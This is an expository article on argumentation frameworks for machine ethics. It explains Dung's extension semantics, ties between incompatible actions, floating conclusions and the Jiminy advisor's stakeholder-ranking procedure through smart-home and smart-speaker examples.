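# Choosing between equally justified actions in argumentation-based moral decision making

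## Arguments, attacks and extensions

Argumentation-based moral decision making is an approach in machine ethics, the study of how to build moral constraints into autonomous systems. A program that uses this approach takes norms from the machine's stakeholders, typically its users, its manufacturer and the law of the place where it operates. It turns these norms into arguments about what the machine should do, records which arguments conflict, and computes which of them a reasoner can accept together. It then recommends an action, such as "alert the parents", and lists the arguments that support it.

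This approach is attractive because stakeholders need not share an ethical theory, or have one at all. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a component that represents each stakeholder by a list of norms and looks for a position acceptable to all of them. It is designed to avoid both majority rule and a fixed ranking between the law and the user. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) applies the approach to contractualism, an ethical theory that judges actions by principles no one could reasonably reject, and illustrates it with a household example.

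### From a norm to an argument

In the Jiminy advisor, a norm is a conditional rule that belongs to a stakeholder. It has the form φ₁, …, φₙ ⇒ φ, which means that if all the conditions on the left hold, the conclusion on the right follows. Liao and colleagues use three kinds of norm. The conclusion of a regulative norm is an obligation. A constitutive norm classifies a situation, for example by counting a signature as a contract. A permissive norm states an exception to an obligation.

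Suppose a smart speaker stores what it hears, and its user holds the norm that devices which collect user data should protect their users' privacy. The fact that the speaker collects user data meets the norm's condition, so the obligation to protect privacy follows. The fact, the norm and the obligation together make up one argument. This step looks like ordinary "if p then q; p; therefore q", but its conclusion is provisional because another argument may overturn it.

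Arguments can also chain several norms together. Suppose the manufacturer has registered as a company in Norway. Under one norm, registration counts as doing business legally in Norway, and under another, anyone who does so must comply with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation. The argument for complying with the GDPR then contains a smaller argument about the company's legal status. However, the system does not allow a chain to continue from an obligation. Inferring that the company does business legally merely because it ought to register would be a kind of wishful thinking.

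Argument A attacks argument B when A's conclusion is contrary to the conclusion of B or of one of B's parts. The stakeholders share a table that lists which statements are contrary to which, and the table need not be symmetric. In the speaker example, the argument for protecting privacy attacks the argument for reporting a threat found in the recordings, but the reporting argument does not attack back. This one-way attack comes from an entry in the table, so whoever writes the table has already made a decision with moral consequences.

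An attack is a defeat only if it succeeds once priorities are taken into account. Plain facts outrank classifications and obligations, and classifications and permissions outrank obligations. Two obligations have the same rank. This matters most for ties, because when each obligation is contrary to the other, their arguments defeat each other. No priorities come into play in the examples that follow, so every attack in them is a defeat.

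### Several stakeholders in one graph

The program combines the stakeholders' arguments and works out the defeats again across all of them. Conflicts within one stakeholder's norms remain, and new conflicts appear between arguments from different stakeholders. The result is a graph in which each argument is a node and each attack is an arrow.

Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, an earlier version of the proposal, give a convenient case. A smart home that monitors air quality detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room, in a place where possession is illegal. It can do nothing, alert the adults, or alert the police as well. The norms and observations yield five arguments:

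- The parents' argument: smoking marijuana counts as bad behaviour, parents should hear of bad behaviour, and once they have, nobody should alert the police.
- The law's argument: a minor who smokes marijuana does something illegal, and the police should hear of illegal behaviour.
- The manufacturer's argument: the company should do good to its customers, and so should not report them to the police unless the law requires it.
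- The child's argument: if the smoking has a medical purpose, one cannot infer that it is illegal.
- An argument from observation: the smoking is recreational.

The parents' and the manufacturer's arguments conflict with the law's argument because they reach the opposite conclusion about whether to tell the police. The child's argument attacks the inference from smoking to illegality, but not the claims that the child smoked or that the police should hear of crimes. The observation attacks the child's argument by contradicting the claim that the smoking had a medical purpose.

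Once the graph exists, the method ignores the content of the arguments. In the handbook chapter *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin stress how drastic this simplification is. An argument keeps only its identity and its place in the pattern of attacks, with no record of where it came from, who put it forward or how much is at stake. The advantage is that the same mathematics then applies to any subject.

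### Which arguments can stand together

The mathematics comes from *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995). An argument deserves acceptance if one can answer every attack on it, possibly using other arguments that one also accepts. One therefore evaluates sets of arguments rather than single arguments.

Formally, an argumentation graph is a pair (*AR*, *attacks*), where *AR* is a set of arguments and *attacks* is a relation between them. Let *S* be any set of arguments from *AR*. The definitions build on one another:

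- *S* is conflict-free if no member of *S* attacks a member of *S*. This also excludes any argument that attacks itself.
- *S* defends an argument *X* if, for every argument that attacks *X*, some member of *S* attacks that attacker.
- *S* is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- *S* is a complete extension if it is admissible and contains every argument that it defends.
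- *S* is the grounded extension if it is the smallest complete extension.
- *S* is a preferred extension if it is admissible and no larger admissible set contains it.
- *S* is a stable extension if it is conflict-free and attacks every argument outside it.

An extension is a set of arguments that one of these rules allows a reasoner to accept. According to Baroni and colleagues, the grounded extension contains only what one cannot avoid accepting, while a preferred extension contains as much as one can reasonably accept. A stable extension attacks every argument outside it, so it leaves no argument undecided.

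We can compute the grounded extension of a finite graph by starting with the empty set and repeatedly applying *F*, where *F*(*S*) is the set of all arguments that *S* defends. *F*(∅) is the set of arguments that nothing attacks, since these need no defence. The next round adds the arguments that those defend, and so on until a round adds nothing new. The procedure involves no choices, which helps explain why every graph has exactly one grounded extension. This extension is contained in every complete extension, and therefore in every preferred one.

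A preferred extension also always exists, because the empty set is admissible in any graph (it has no members to defend) and Dung proved that every admissible set is part of some preferred extension. Every stable extension is preferred, but a stable extension may not exist. For example, there is none when three arguments each attack the next in a ring. Each argument attacks the only one that could defend it, so the only admissible set is the empty set, which is not stable because it attacks none of the three arguments.

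### A chain of attacks

Leaving aside the parents and the manufacturer for now, part of the smart-home case consists of three arguments. Argument C is the law's argument for alerting the police. Argument B, the child's argument that medical use does not count as illegal, attacks C. Argument A, the observation that the use was recreational, attacks B. There are no other attacks.

Three arguments give eight possible sets. Any set that contains both A and B, or both B and C, has an internal attack. The conflict-free sets are therefore ∅, {A}, {B}, {C} and {A, C}.

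The empty set is trivially admissible, and {A} is admissible because nothing attacks A. {B} is not admissible because A attacks B and B does not attack A. Similarly, {C} is not admissible because B attacks C and C does not attack B. But {A, C} is admissible because A defends C by attacking B.

Of the three admissible sets, only {A, C} is complete. The empty set defends A, which has no attackers, but does not contain it, and {A} defends C but does not contain it. Since *F*(∅) = {A}, *F*({A}) = {A, C} and *F*({A, C}) = {A, C}, the grounded extension is {A, C}. It is also the only preferred extension, and it is stable because it attacks B, the only argument outside it. Every definition gives the same extension, so the house has a clear recommendation to alert the police. The explanation is that an observation answered the objection that the use might be medical.

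Dung showed that this agreement is no accident. Call a graph well-founded if one cannot trace attacks backwards forever, from an argument to an attacker, to an attacker of that attacker, and so on. Every well-founded graph has exactly one complete extension, which is at once grounded, preferred and stable. In a finite graph, the only way to trace attacks backwards forever is to go round in a circle. It follows that a finite graph with several extensions must contain a cycle of attacks. (The converse does not hold. The ring of three is a cycle, and its only complete extension is the empty one.)

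### Two arguments that attack each other

The shortest cycle between different arguments has length two, as when an argument for "alert the parents" and an argument for "alert the police" attack each other. Liao and colleagues use this pair of obligations as their example of a moral dilemma between stakeholders. The actions are incompatible because of a norm like the parents' rule in the smart-home case, which keeps the police out once the parents know. Without such a norm, the house could send both messages.

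The two arguments form four possible sets. The set containing both has an internal conflict, which leaves ∅, {alert the parents} and {alert the police}. All three are admissible, because each argument defends itself by attacking its only attacker.

All three are also complete. The empty set was not complete in the chain, but it is here because each argument has an attacker and the empty set defends neither argument. Each one-member set defends only its own member. The grounded extension is the smallest of the three, the empty set. The preferred extensions are the largest, {alert the parents} and {alert the police}. Both are stable, since each attacks the one argument outside it.

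Dung discusses a graph of this shape under the name "Nixon diamond". Nixon was a Quaker, which is a reason to think he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which is a reason to think he was not. Without more information, one can consistently accept either view or neither.

When a graph has several extensions, an argument may belong to some but not others, so there are two standard definitions of acceptance. A reasoner accepts an argument sceptically if it belongs to every extension of the chosen kind, and credulously if it belongs to at least one. Under the preferred extensions of the parents-and-police graph, a sceptical reasoner accepts neither argument, because each is missing from one extension. A credulous reasoner accepts both, even though they conflict and so never appear in the same extension. Under the grounded extension, the two definitions coincide because there is only one extension,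 and the reasoner accepts nothing.

The same happens in the full smart-home graph. Nothing attacks the observation that the use was recreational, and it defeats the child's argument. This leaves the law's argument opposed to those of the parents and the manufacturer. Liao and colleagues (2019) report two preferred extensions, one containing the observation and the law's argument, the other containing the observation and the arguments of the parents and the manufacturer. Only the observation is in both, so it is the only argument sceptically accepted. It indicates why the teenager was smoking but not whom the house should call.

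### The problem of the tie

A reasoner who only forms beliefs may be able to stop here. Someone who cannot tell whether Nixon was a pacifist, for example, can suspend judgement. A machine that has to act must still choose, because doing nothing is also an action, and in the smart-home case it is one of the three options under dispute. The graph supports two incompatible actions, each with a complete defence against the other, and contains no reason to prefer either.

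Choosing another kind of extension does not help much. Liao and colleagues note that the choice greatly affects the recommendations a machine receives, and they use preferred extensions in their main example. The grounded extension is unique and efficient to compute, but it easily leads to empty recommendations. Stable extensions may not exist, which leaves nothing to recommend. In the parents-and-police graph, the possible results are no recommendation or a tie.

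No other definition of this type could do better, because swapping the two arguments in that graph leaves the pattern of attacks unchanged. A rule that uses only this pattern must therefore treat the arguments alike, so it can return both or neither, but not just one. To pick a single action, a method has to use something that the graph leaves out, such as the importance of the values at stake, the authority of a stakeholder, the number of people on each side, or a coin toss.

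Liao and colleagues list as a disadvantage of their approach that "two or more options can be equally justified". Their advisor has a procedure for removing such conflicts, but it may still fail to reach a single agreement. In defence of the approach, they say that ties also occur with other ways of reaching agreement, including the methods of social choice theory (the study of voting and collective decisions). They add that argumentation makes the resulting agreements fairly easy to explain.

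Both points seem fair as a defence of argumentation against its rivals, but neither removes the tie. The same paper acknowledges that when its whole procedure leaves several incompatible extensions, the advisor "still has to pass a recommendation to the agent".

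## When several extensions mean several actions

The parents-and-police graph has two preferred extensions, each supporting a different action. Larger graphs rarely have exactly one action per extension. A program may find a thousand extensions that all support calling the parents, or just two that support calling different people. To tell whether actions are tied, one has to know where the additional extensions come from and which actions they support.

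### Even and odd cycles

In a finite graph without cycles, every argument either belongs to the grounded extension or is attacked by an argument in it. Such a graph therefore has only one extension, and the reasoner has no choice to make.

Choices arise when attacks form a cycle of even length. If four witnesses stand in a ring and each calls the next one unreliable, one can believe the first and third, whose testimony discredits the second and fourth, or believe the second and fourth instead. *Notes on Abstract Argumentation Theory* (2018) shows that every even cycle has two preferred extensions, each containing every other argument in the cycle. The smallest such cycle is two arguments that attack each other.

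Conversely, any finite graph with two preferred extensions, *P* and *Q*, must contain an even cycle. The two must conflict somewhere, because otherwise their union would be a larger admissible set and neither would be preferred. So a member of one, say *q*₁ in *Q*, attacks a member of *P*. Since *P* defends its members, some *p*₁ in *P* attacks *q*₁. Since *Q* defends its members, some *q*₂ in *Q* attacks *p*₁, and so on without end. Because the graph is finite, this chain must eventually repeat an argument, which forms a cycle. No argument in the chain belongs to both extensions, since an extension would then attack itself. Every step therefore switches between *P* and *Q*, so the cycle has an even number of steps.

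An even cycle makes a second extension possible but does not guarantee one. Suppose the house detects that the parents are not answering, and this observation attacks the argument for alerting them. The arguments for alerting the parents and alerting the police still attack each other, but the only preferred extension now contains the observation and the argument for alerting the police.

Odd cycles can leave the machine with no recommendation at all, rather than a tie. Three witnesses in a ring, like any ring of three, have no stable extension, and their only preferred extension is the empty set. *Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (2014) lists the general results that a graph with no stable extension must contain an odd cycle, and that in a graph without odd cycles the preferred and stable extensions are the same.

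It is hard to see why four witnesses should allow two positions and three witnesses none. *Transfer of semantics from argumentation frameworks to logic programming* (2011) discusses alternative definitions that treat odd and even cycles alike. One of them, CF2, drops the requirement of defence and selects the largest conflict-free sets within a cycle. For three witnesses it gives three extensions, each containing one witness. If the three arguments supported three different actions, CF2 would produce a three-way tie instead of no position.

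### How many extensions a graph can have

Each independent mutual attack doubles the number of preferred extensions, so ten of them, involving only twenty arguments, produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Suppose one pair concerns whether to alert the parents or the police, and the other nine have no bearing on that choice. Then 512 extensions support each action, and the machine has two actions to choose from. If none of the ten pairs concerned the action, there would still be 1,024 extensions but no tie between actions.

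*On the Maximal and Average Numbers of Stable Extensions* shows that arranging arguments in groups of three yields more stable extensions than arranging them in pairs. If *n* arguments are divided into groups of *k*, and every member of a group attacks all the others in it, each stable extension contains exactly one argument from each group. There are therefore *k*^(*n*/*k*) stable extensions. This number is largest when *k* is *e*, about 2.718, and the best whole number is 3.

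Baumann and Strass also prove that no other arrangement has more stable extensions, so a graph with *n* arguments has at most 3^(*n*/3), or about 1.44^*n*. They first make every attack mutual and remove all self-attacks, which preserves every stable extension. The stable extensions of the resulting graph are the conflict-free sets to which no argument can be added without creating a conflict. Graph theorists have known the maximum number of such sets since 1965.

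Ulbricht (2021) reports in *On the Maximal Number of Complete Extensions in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* that later work extended the bound to preferred extensions. Ulbricht proves that there can be far more complete extensions, up to 3^(*n*/2) for even *n*. Arranging the arguments in pairs gives the most complete extensions, because each one may contain either member of a pair or neither.

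| Arguments | Preferred extensions if all arguments form mutual-attack pairs | Most preferred extensions possible | Most complete extensions possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 36 | 243 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1,458 | 59,049 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 59,049 | 14,348,907 |

### The cost of checking them

A program can check whether a given argument belongs to at least one preferred extension (credulous acceptance) or to all of them (sceptical acceptance) without listing every extension. Both checks can be computationally hard.

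Credulous acceptance is NP-complete, which means that a program can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The standard proof, which Fichte, Hecher and colleagues (2026) restate in *Diversity of Extensions in Abstract Argumentation*, turns a logical formula into a graph. Each variable becomes a pair of arguments, "true" and "false", that attack each other. Each clause becomes an argument that attacks a final argument φ, and the choices that satisfy a clause attack that clause. An admissible set that contains φ must defeat every clause, so its choices make the whole formula true. Finding such a set therefore means solving the satisfiability problem, the classic NP-complete problem.

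Sceptical acceptance is harder still. An argument *X* belongs to every preferred extension exactly when every admissible set without *X* has a larger admissible set that contains it. Checking this involves one search inside another, first through the admissible sets without *X* and then, for each, through the larger sets that contain it. Each search can cover exponentially many sets. The problem is complete for the class Π₂ᴾ, one level above NP in the hierarchy computer scientists use to classify such problems by difficulty, so even a program that could solve NP problems instantly would still face a hard search.

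When the preferred extension is unique, the two questions have the same answer, which allows a shortcut. *Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) states that, for the extension to be unique, one admissible set must contain all the others. These are worst cases, and the five arguments of the smart-home example pose no difficulty. Computation time could matter to an advisor that merges long lists of norms and has only seconds to answer.

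### From extensions to actions

When a program has several extensions, they may all recommend the same action, or they may recommend different actions that the machine can perform together. There is a tie only when they recommend contrary actions.

The Jiminy advisor makes the same distinction. Liao and colleagues define a moral dilemma as a pair of contrary obligations that occur in the extensions and concern the decision at hand. If there is no such pair, the advisor recommends every obligation that occurs in at least one extension, so it does not need a unique extension.

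Pooling obligations from different extensions can also lead the advisor to recommend a combination of actions that no single extension supports. Suppose a sensor detects smoke. Under one stakeholder's norms the smoke counts as a fire and the house should sound the alarm, while under another's it counts as cooking fumes and the house should open the windows. The two classifications attack each other, so there are two preferred extensions. Unless someone has listed the two actions as contrary, the advisor will recommend both, although opening the windows may feed a fire.

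When extensions support contrary actions, the distance between them may be informative. Fichte and colleagues measure the distance between two extensions by counting the arguments that belong to exactly one of them. In their example, a doctor under time pressure can start treatment X, start treatment Y, or wait for more data, and each option has one stable extension. The extensions for X and Y share no arguments and are at distance six, while each is at distance four from the extension for waiting. Fichte and colleagues interpret a large distance as deep disagreement and a small one as near-consensus.

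However, the distance between two extensions is a poor guide to how much their recommended actions differ. In the graph with ten mutual attacks, two extensions that disagree only about whom to call differ by two arguments, while two that agree only about whom to call differ by eighteen. By this measure, the pair with contrary actions is close to consensus. The measure describes how much reasoning two positions share, which is useful in a negotiation, but a machine still has to compare the recommended actions.

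### Moral dilemmas and normative conflicts

Multiple extensions can arise from contrary obligations, but also from disagreement between stakeholders about how to classify a situation. Liao and colleagues call such disagreements normative conflicts and distinguish them from moral dilemmas. In their example, a recorded conversation counts as blasphemy for one stakeholder but not for another. This disagreement is about what happened and does not yet determine what anyone should do.

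A normative conflict may lead to a moral dilemma. If blasphemy is something to report, the first stakeholder concludes that the machine should alert the police, and the second does not. Liao and colleagues informally call this a dilemma, but it does not meet their formal definition because the second stakeholder has no obligation to report, rather than an obligation not to report.

One preferred extension contains the classification as blasphemy and the obligation to alert the police, while the other contains only the denial that it was blasphemy. Because neither extension contains an obligation contrary to one in the other, the advisor follows the formal rule, pools the obligations from both, and recommends alerting the police. The stakeholder who rejects the charge can prevent this only by supplying a contrary obligation, such as a duty to protect the household's privacy, or a permission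 that blocks the duty to report.

The distinction also affects what could end the disagreement. Liao and colleagues list several ways to challenge the recommendation to call the police: the speakers may be children, the conversation may not meet the definition of blasphemy, the country may have no duty to report it, or privacy may be more important. Better information could settle whether the speakers are children, and a legal source could settle how blasphemy is defined and whether there is a duty to report it. If the stakeholders agree on all of these points but not on whether privacy matters more, no further fact about the conversation will resolve the disagreement.

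### One action for incompatible reasons

When every extension supports the same action, there is no tie, but the extensions may not share a reason for it. Suppose a smart home detects the sound of breaking glass while its owner is out. Under one norm the sound counts as a burglary, and under another it counts as an accident. Both classifications lead to an obligation to call the owner. The classifications exclude each other, so there are two preferred extensions, and no argument for calling the owner belongs to both.

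Logicians call such a result a floating conclusion when every extension supports it, but through different and conflicting arguments. Sceptical acceptance can then mean keeping only the arguments found in every extension, which gives the reasoner no reason to call the owner, or keeping the conclusions found in every extension, in which case the reasoner will call.

Most logicians took the second reading for granted until Horty (2002) questioned it in *Skepticism and floating conclusions*. In his main example, a man's parents are both about to die, and each has half a million dollars. The man wants to buy a yacht and must put down a large deposit now, which he will lose unless he inherits at least half a million. His brother writes that their father is leaving his money to the brother and their mother is leaving hers to the man. His sister writes that their mother is leaving her money to the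 sister and their father is leaving his to the man. Both siblings have always been reliable, and the man has no way to learn more.

The letters contradict each other, so there are two extensions. The man inherits half a million in both, so a reasoner who accepts floating conclusions would pay the deposit. Horty thinks refusing is at least coherent. If only the brother had written, it would be reasonable to rely on his letter. The sister's letter should lower the man's confidence, even though she also writes that he will inherit. A floating conclusion is therefore less secure than one supported by an argument common to all extensions, and a cautious reasoner may reject the first kind but accept the second.

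Inferring that a claim is true because every extension supports it works only if one of the extensions is correct. At least one sibling must be wrong, but both may be. The father may be leaving his money to the brother and the mother hers to the sister, in which case the man gets nothing.

One objection Horty considers is that each letter makes two separate claims. If a program treats them separately, it finds four extensions, including one in which he inherits nothing, so the floating conclusion no longer follows. Horty calls this "wishful formalization" because it adjusts the input to get the desired output. Another objection is that the example depends on the size of the deposit, since many people would risk one dollar on the same evidence. He finds this intriguing, but points out that it would require a logic that grades conclusions by their degree of support instead of accepting or rejecting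 them.

Prakken, in *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*, agrees with some of these verdicts but explains them differently. If one witness says that the suspect stabbed the victim and another says that he shot the victim, one should not conclude that the suspect killed the victim. Prakken attributes this to an unstated premise that witnesses who contradict each other lose credibility. Once this premise is in the graph, it defeats both testimonies, so no floating conclusion arises.

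Other floating conclusions seem sound. Brygt Rykkje was born in Holland, which suggests that he is Dutch, but has a Norwegian name, which suggests that he is Norwegian. Either way, he probably likes ice skating. The two generalisations conflict in his case, but neither makes the other less reliable.

Schuster, Broersen and Prakken (2023), in *On Floating Conclusions*, compare ten such examples and propose accepting floating conclusions by default, with two exceptions. The first is when the conflict discredits the sources, as with the siblings and the murder witnesses. The second is when there is a plausible middle position from which the conclusion does not follow. For example, someone who works in Vancouver and whose spouse lives in Toronto probably lives in one of the two cities, but someone who works in College Park, Maryland, and whose spouse lives in Alexandria, Virginia, may well live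 between them, in Washington. The proposal rests on intuitions they gathered informally, mostly from academics, but it explains the examples better than always accepting or always rejecting floating conclusions. They also quote a later book in which Horty himself entertains the idea that floating conclusions are generally acceptable, with exceptions.

### From belief to action

The yacht and broken glass examples both concern an action whose value depends on a fact. If the sound of breaking glass came from a television, both classifications are wrong and the call to the owner is unnecessary. The objection about stakes is awkward for a theory of logic, but it is sensible here. A floating recommendation is good enough for calling the owner, because an unnecessary call does little harm. But an unnecessary police raid does a lot of harm, so a designer could reasonably require a reason that holds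 in every extension.

Conflicts between obligations are less damaging than conflicts between testimonies. Schuster and colleagues discuss a student who wants to study in Amsterdam, where her boyfriend is, and in Utrecht, where her best friend is. Housing is scarce in both cities, so she can expect trouble finding a room. Her two desires conflict, but neither is evidence that the other is mistaken. The same seems true of norms. If the law requires a machine to give a recording to the police, and the user requires it to give the recording only to the parents, the machine should not delete the recording tonight. Similarly, Prakken argues that a judge who faces two interpretations of a legal norm need not choose between them if the defendant has committed a tort under both.

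A machine that ignores a floating recommendation to call the owner has in effect chosen to wait, which no extension recommends. Caution can still be right, but the graph should include the reason for it, such as an argument that the microphone often mistakes television noise for breaking glass. If that argument withstands counterarguments, some or all of the extensions will no longer recommend the call.

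How much agreement on reasons an action requires may also be a policy choice. In an example from Schuster and colleagues, police find stolen jewellery in a man's car. He either stole it or bought stolen goods, and both are crimes. By their account, German law allows a court to convict him of the lesser offence, while Dutch law requires evidence of which crime he committed. The Jiminy advisor's rule is closer to the German one because it collects obligations from the extensions without checking whether the same argument supports them in each. A designer who wanted the Dutch standard for serious actions, such as reporting someone to the police, would have to add it.

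## How the Jiminy advisor tries to remove a tie in four steps

When the Jiminy advisor finds contrary obligations, it first checks whether the stakeholders' own norms can settle the matter. The procedure that Liao and colleagues published in 2023 has four levels, and the advisor looks for a moral dilemma at each:

1. Each stakeholder has a separate graph.
2. One graph contains all the stakeholders' arguments.
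3. The graph also contains arguments that combine norms from different stakeholders.
4. The advisor ranks the stakeholders and redraws the defeats to match.

Levels two and three can remove a tie only if they reveal an argument or a defeat that changes the graph. Otherwise the advisor needs level four, which supplies information from outside the stakeholders' norms. In the 2019 version by Liao and colleagues, this information was an ordering of values. In the 2023 version, it is a ranking of stakeholders that can change with the circumstances.

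### The smart speaker

Liao and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a smart speaker that records a household and finds information about a serious danger to society, such as an event that could kill many people. Nobody disputes four facts: the manufacturer made the speaker, the speaker collects user data, the data reveal a threat, and the manufacturer has registered as a company in Norway. Three stakeholders supply two norms each:

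- The law: if a company has made a device, the device should comply with the law. A company that does business legally in Norway should comply with the GDPR.
- The user: a device that collects user data should protect its users' privacy. A device that finds a threat should report it to the authorities.
- The manufacturer: a device that finds a threat should collect user data without explicit permission. Registering as a company in Norway counts as doing business there legally.

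From these norms and facts the advisor builds six arguments. Its own norms about the ranking of stakeholders add two more.

| Argument | Conclusion | Whose norms it uses | First appears at |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Comply with the law | Law | Level 1 |
| A2 | Protect privacy | User | Level 1 |
| A3 | Report the threat | User | Level 1 |
| A4 | The manufacturer does business in Norway | Manufacturer | Level 1 |
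| A5 | Collect data without permission | Manufacturer | Level 1 |
| A6 | Comply with the GDPR | Manufacturer and law | Level 3 |
| A7 | The law outranks the manufacturer | Advisor | Level 4 |
| A8 | The law outranks the user | Advisor | Level 4 |

The shared table of contraries produces these defeats:

- A1 and A2 defeat each other.
- A2 and A5 defeat each other.
- A5 and A6 defeat each other.
- A5 defeats A1, but A1 does not defeat A5.
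- A2 defeats A3, but A3 does not defeat A2.

The speaker's options change from level to level. In the next table, each pair of braces holds the obligations from one preferred extension.

| Level | Recommendations | Pairs of contrary obligations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {law}, {collect}, {protect} | 3 |
| 2 | {collect, report}, {protect} | 2 |
| 3 | {law, report, GDPR}, {collect, report}, {GDPR, protect} | 5 |
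| 4 | {law, report, GDPR} | 0 |

### From three positions to two

At level one, each stakeholder's graph has a single preferred extension. The law's graph contains only A1. The law's other norm, about the GDPR, has no effect yet because none of the law's own norms establishes that the manufacturer does business in Norway. The manufacturer's graph contains A4 and A5, which do not conflict. The user's graph contains A2 and A3, and A2 defeats A3, so on balance the user wants privacy. The advisor therefore has three recommendations, each contrary to the other two.

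At level two, the advisor combines the arguments into one graph. A2 and A5 attack A1, the argument for complying with the law. A1 defeats A2 but not A5, so a preferred extension can contain A1 only if it also contains an argument that defeats A5. Only A2 defeats A5, and it cannot be in the same extension as A1 because A1 defeats it. No preferred extension therefore contains A1, so the advisor no longer considers complying with the law.

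This leaves A2 and A5, which defeat each other. An extension with A5 excludes A2, so it can include A3, whose only attacker is A2. An extension with A2 excludes both A3 and A5. Nothing attacks A4, so it belongs to both extensions. The preferred extensions are {A3, A4, A5} and {A2, A4}, so the speaker can either collect data and report the threat or protect privacy.

The law's argument, A1, is in no preferred extension because of one entry in the table of contraries. If complying with the law and collecting data without permission were contrary in both directions, A1 could counterattack both arguments that attack it, and {A1, A3, A4} would be a third preferred extension. The argument for reporting the threat, which was rejected in the user's own graph, is now reinstated because the manufacturer's argument defeats the one for privacy.

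The 2023 paper's summary list of defeats for the example omits A2's defeat of A5. The text just above the list includes it, and the two extensions require it. Without that defeat, nothing would defeat A5, the only preferred extension would be {A3, A4, A5}, and there would be no tie to resolve.

### Pooling the norms

At level three, an argument may use norms from several stakeholders. A6, for example, combines the manufacturer's norm about registration with the law's norm about the GDPR, and it could not be built from either stakeholder's norms alone.

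A5 and A6 defeat each other, so A6 now defends A1 against A5. Because A1 does not defeat A6, there is a new preferred extension, {A1, A3, A4, A6}, in which the speaker complies with the law. A6 is also compatible with A2, so {A2, A4, A6} is another preferred extension. The manufacturer's position, {A3, A4, A5}, remains one too because A5 defeats A6.

The tie has become worse. There are three options instead of two, and five pairs of contrary obligations instead of two. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that this level adds new dilemmas and resolves none of the old ones. (A majority count over the three extensions would favour reporting the threat and complying with the GDPR, which occur in two each.)

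One of the three options, {GDPR, protect}, is also strange because the speaker complies with the GDPR but has no obligation to comply with the law, although the GDPR is a law. This happens because the table lists protecting privacy and complying with the law as contrary. The example is only an illustration, but a real table could contain similar entries, and a designer should look for them before adding rules to break the ties they cause.

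### A permission that removes the tie

Pooling can also work as intended. In a variant of the example, Liao and colleagues replace the law's GDPR norm with a permission for companies that do business legally in Norway not to protect their users' privacy. The argument for this permission depends on the manufacturer's norm about registration, so it too appears only at level three. Permissions outrank obligations, so the new argument defeats A2, and A2 cannot defeat it in return.

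According to Liao and colleagues, the permission also defeats A5. The only preferred extension then supports complying with the law and reporting the threat, so the advisor does not have to rank anyone.

Whether A5 is defeated depends on how one reads Liao and colleagues' notation. They write the permission as allowing the opposite of protecting privacy, and they use the same sign to record that complying with the law is an opposite of protecting privacy. If the permission is to comply with the law, A5 attacks it, just as A5 attacks A1. But A5 is an obligation and therefore weaker than the permission. In this system, when an argument attacks a stronger one, the attack fails and the stronger argument defeats the attacker, called a reverse defeat.

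If the permission means only that the company need not protect privacy, it has no connection with A5. A5 then loses its only opponent, A2, and defeats A1. There is still one preferred extension, but it recommends collecting data without permission and reporting the threat. Both readings remove the tie, but the speaker complies with the law under only one of them. Removing the tie therefore doesn't guarantee that the encoding matches what the stakeholders meant.

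### Ranking the stakeholders

In the original example the tie remains after level three, so the advisor turns to its own norms. These determine which stakeholder takes priority under which conditions:

- If the device collects user data, the law outranks the manufacturer.
- If the device finds a threat, the law outranks the user.
- If there is no threat, the user outranks the law.

The first two apply and produce A7 and A8. The advisor can also infer that if one stakeholder outranks a second and the second outranks a third, the first outranks the third.

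The advisor compares two conflicting arguments by the stakeholders whose norms they use, ignoring any stakeholder they share. One argument outranks the other if it has at least one stakeholder left and each of its remaining stakeholders outranks all of the other argument's remaining stakeholders. In the example, A1 outranks A2 and A5, and A6 outranks A5.

Lower-ranked arguments can no longer defeat higher-ranked ones, so A2 and A5 stop defeating A1, and A5 stops defeating A6. A5 attacks A1 but is now the weaker of the two, so A1 also defeats A5 (a reverse defeat). Nothing now defeats A1, and it removes both A2 and A5, which leaves A3 unopposed. The only preferred extension contains A1, A3, A4 and A6, together with the two rankings. The speaker complies with the law and the GDPR and reports the threat. It does not protect the user's privacy, and it does not collect data without permission.

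The ranking depends on the situation. If the speaker had established that there was no threat, neither A3 nor A5 would exist, the user would outrank the law, and the speaker would protect privacy and comply with the GDPR. But a smart speaker always collects user data, so for this device the law always outranks the manufacturer. Whether an advisor avoids a fixed ranking, as Liao and colleagues intended, depends entirely on how someone writes these norms. Liao and colleagues take the norms as given and state only that the source of the norms depends on the application. They compare the norms to private international law, whose special rules determine which country's law applies to a cross-border case.

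Taken literally, the rule for comparing arguments has the side effect that an argument always wins if it uses all of its opponent's sources plus one more. A6 uses norms from the manufacturer and the law, while A5 uses only the manufacturer's. Once the advisor ignores the manufacturer, A5 has no stakeholder left, so the law has nobody to outrank. The definition therefore places A6 above A5 even without A7, and would do so even if the advisor ranked the manufacturer above the law. It may be reasonable to favor arguments that draw on more stakeholders, but Liao and colleagues do not argue for this.

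### Rankings that rest on disputed facts

In the smart-speaker example, everyone agrees on the facts that trigger the rankings, but stakeholders can disagree about such facts. Suppose the law outranks the other stakeholders in a life-threatening situation, and the stakeholders disagree about whether the situation is life-threatening. The advisor's problem is then circular, because which rankings hold depends on which extension it accepts, and which sets of arguments are extensions depends on the rankings.

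Liao and colleagues deal with this by adapting a method that Gerhard Brewka proposed in 1994 for reasoning about priorities. The advisor takes a set of arguments without internal defeats, assumes that the rankings in the set hold, and redraws the graph of defeats to match. If the set is an extension of the new graph, it is compatible with its own rankings. Otherwise the advisor discards it.

For example, the advisor adds A7 and A8 to each of the three extensions from level three, so all three lead to the same redrawn graph. The only preferred extension of that graph is the first of the three with A7 and A8 added. The other two fail the test because each contains an argument that A1 now defeats.

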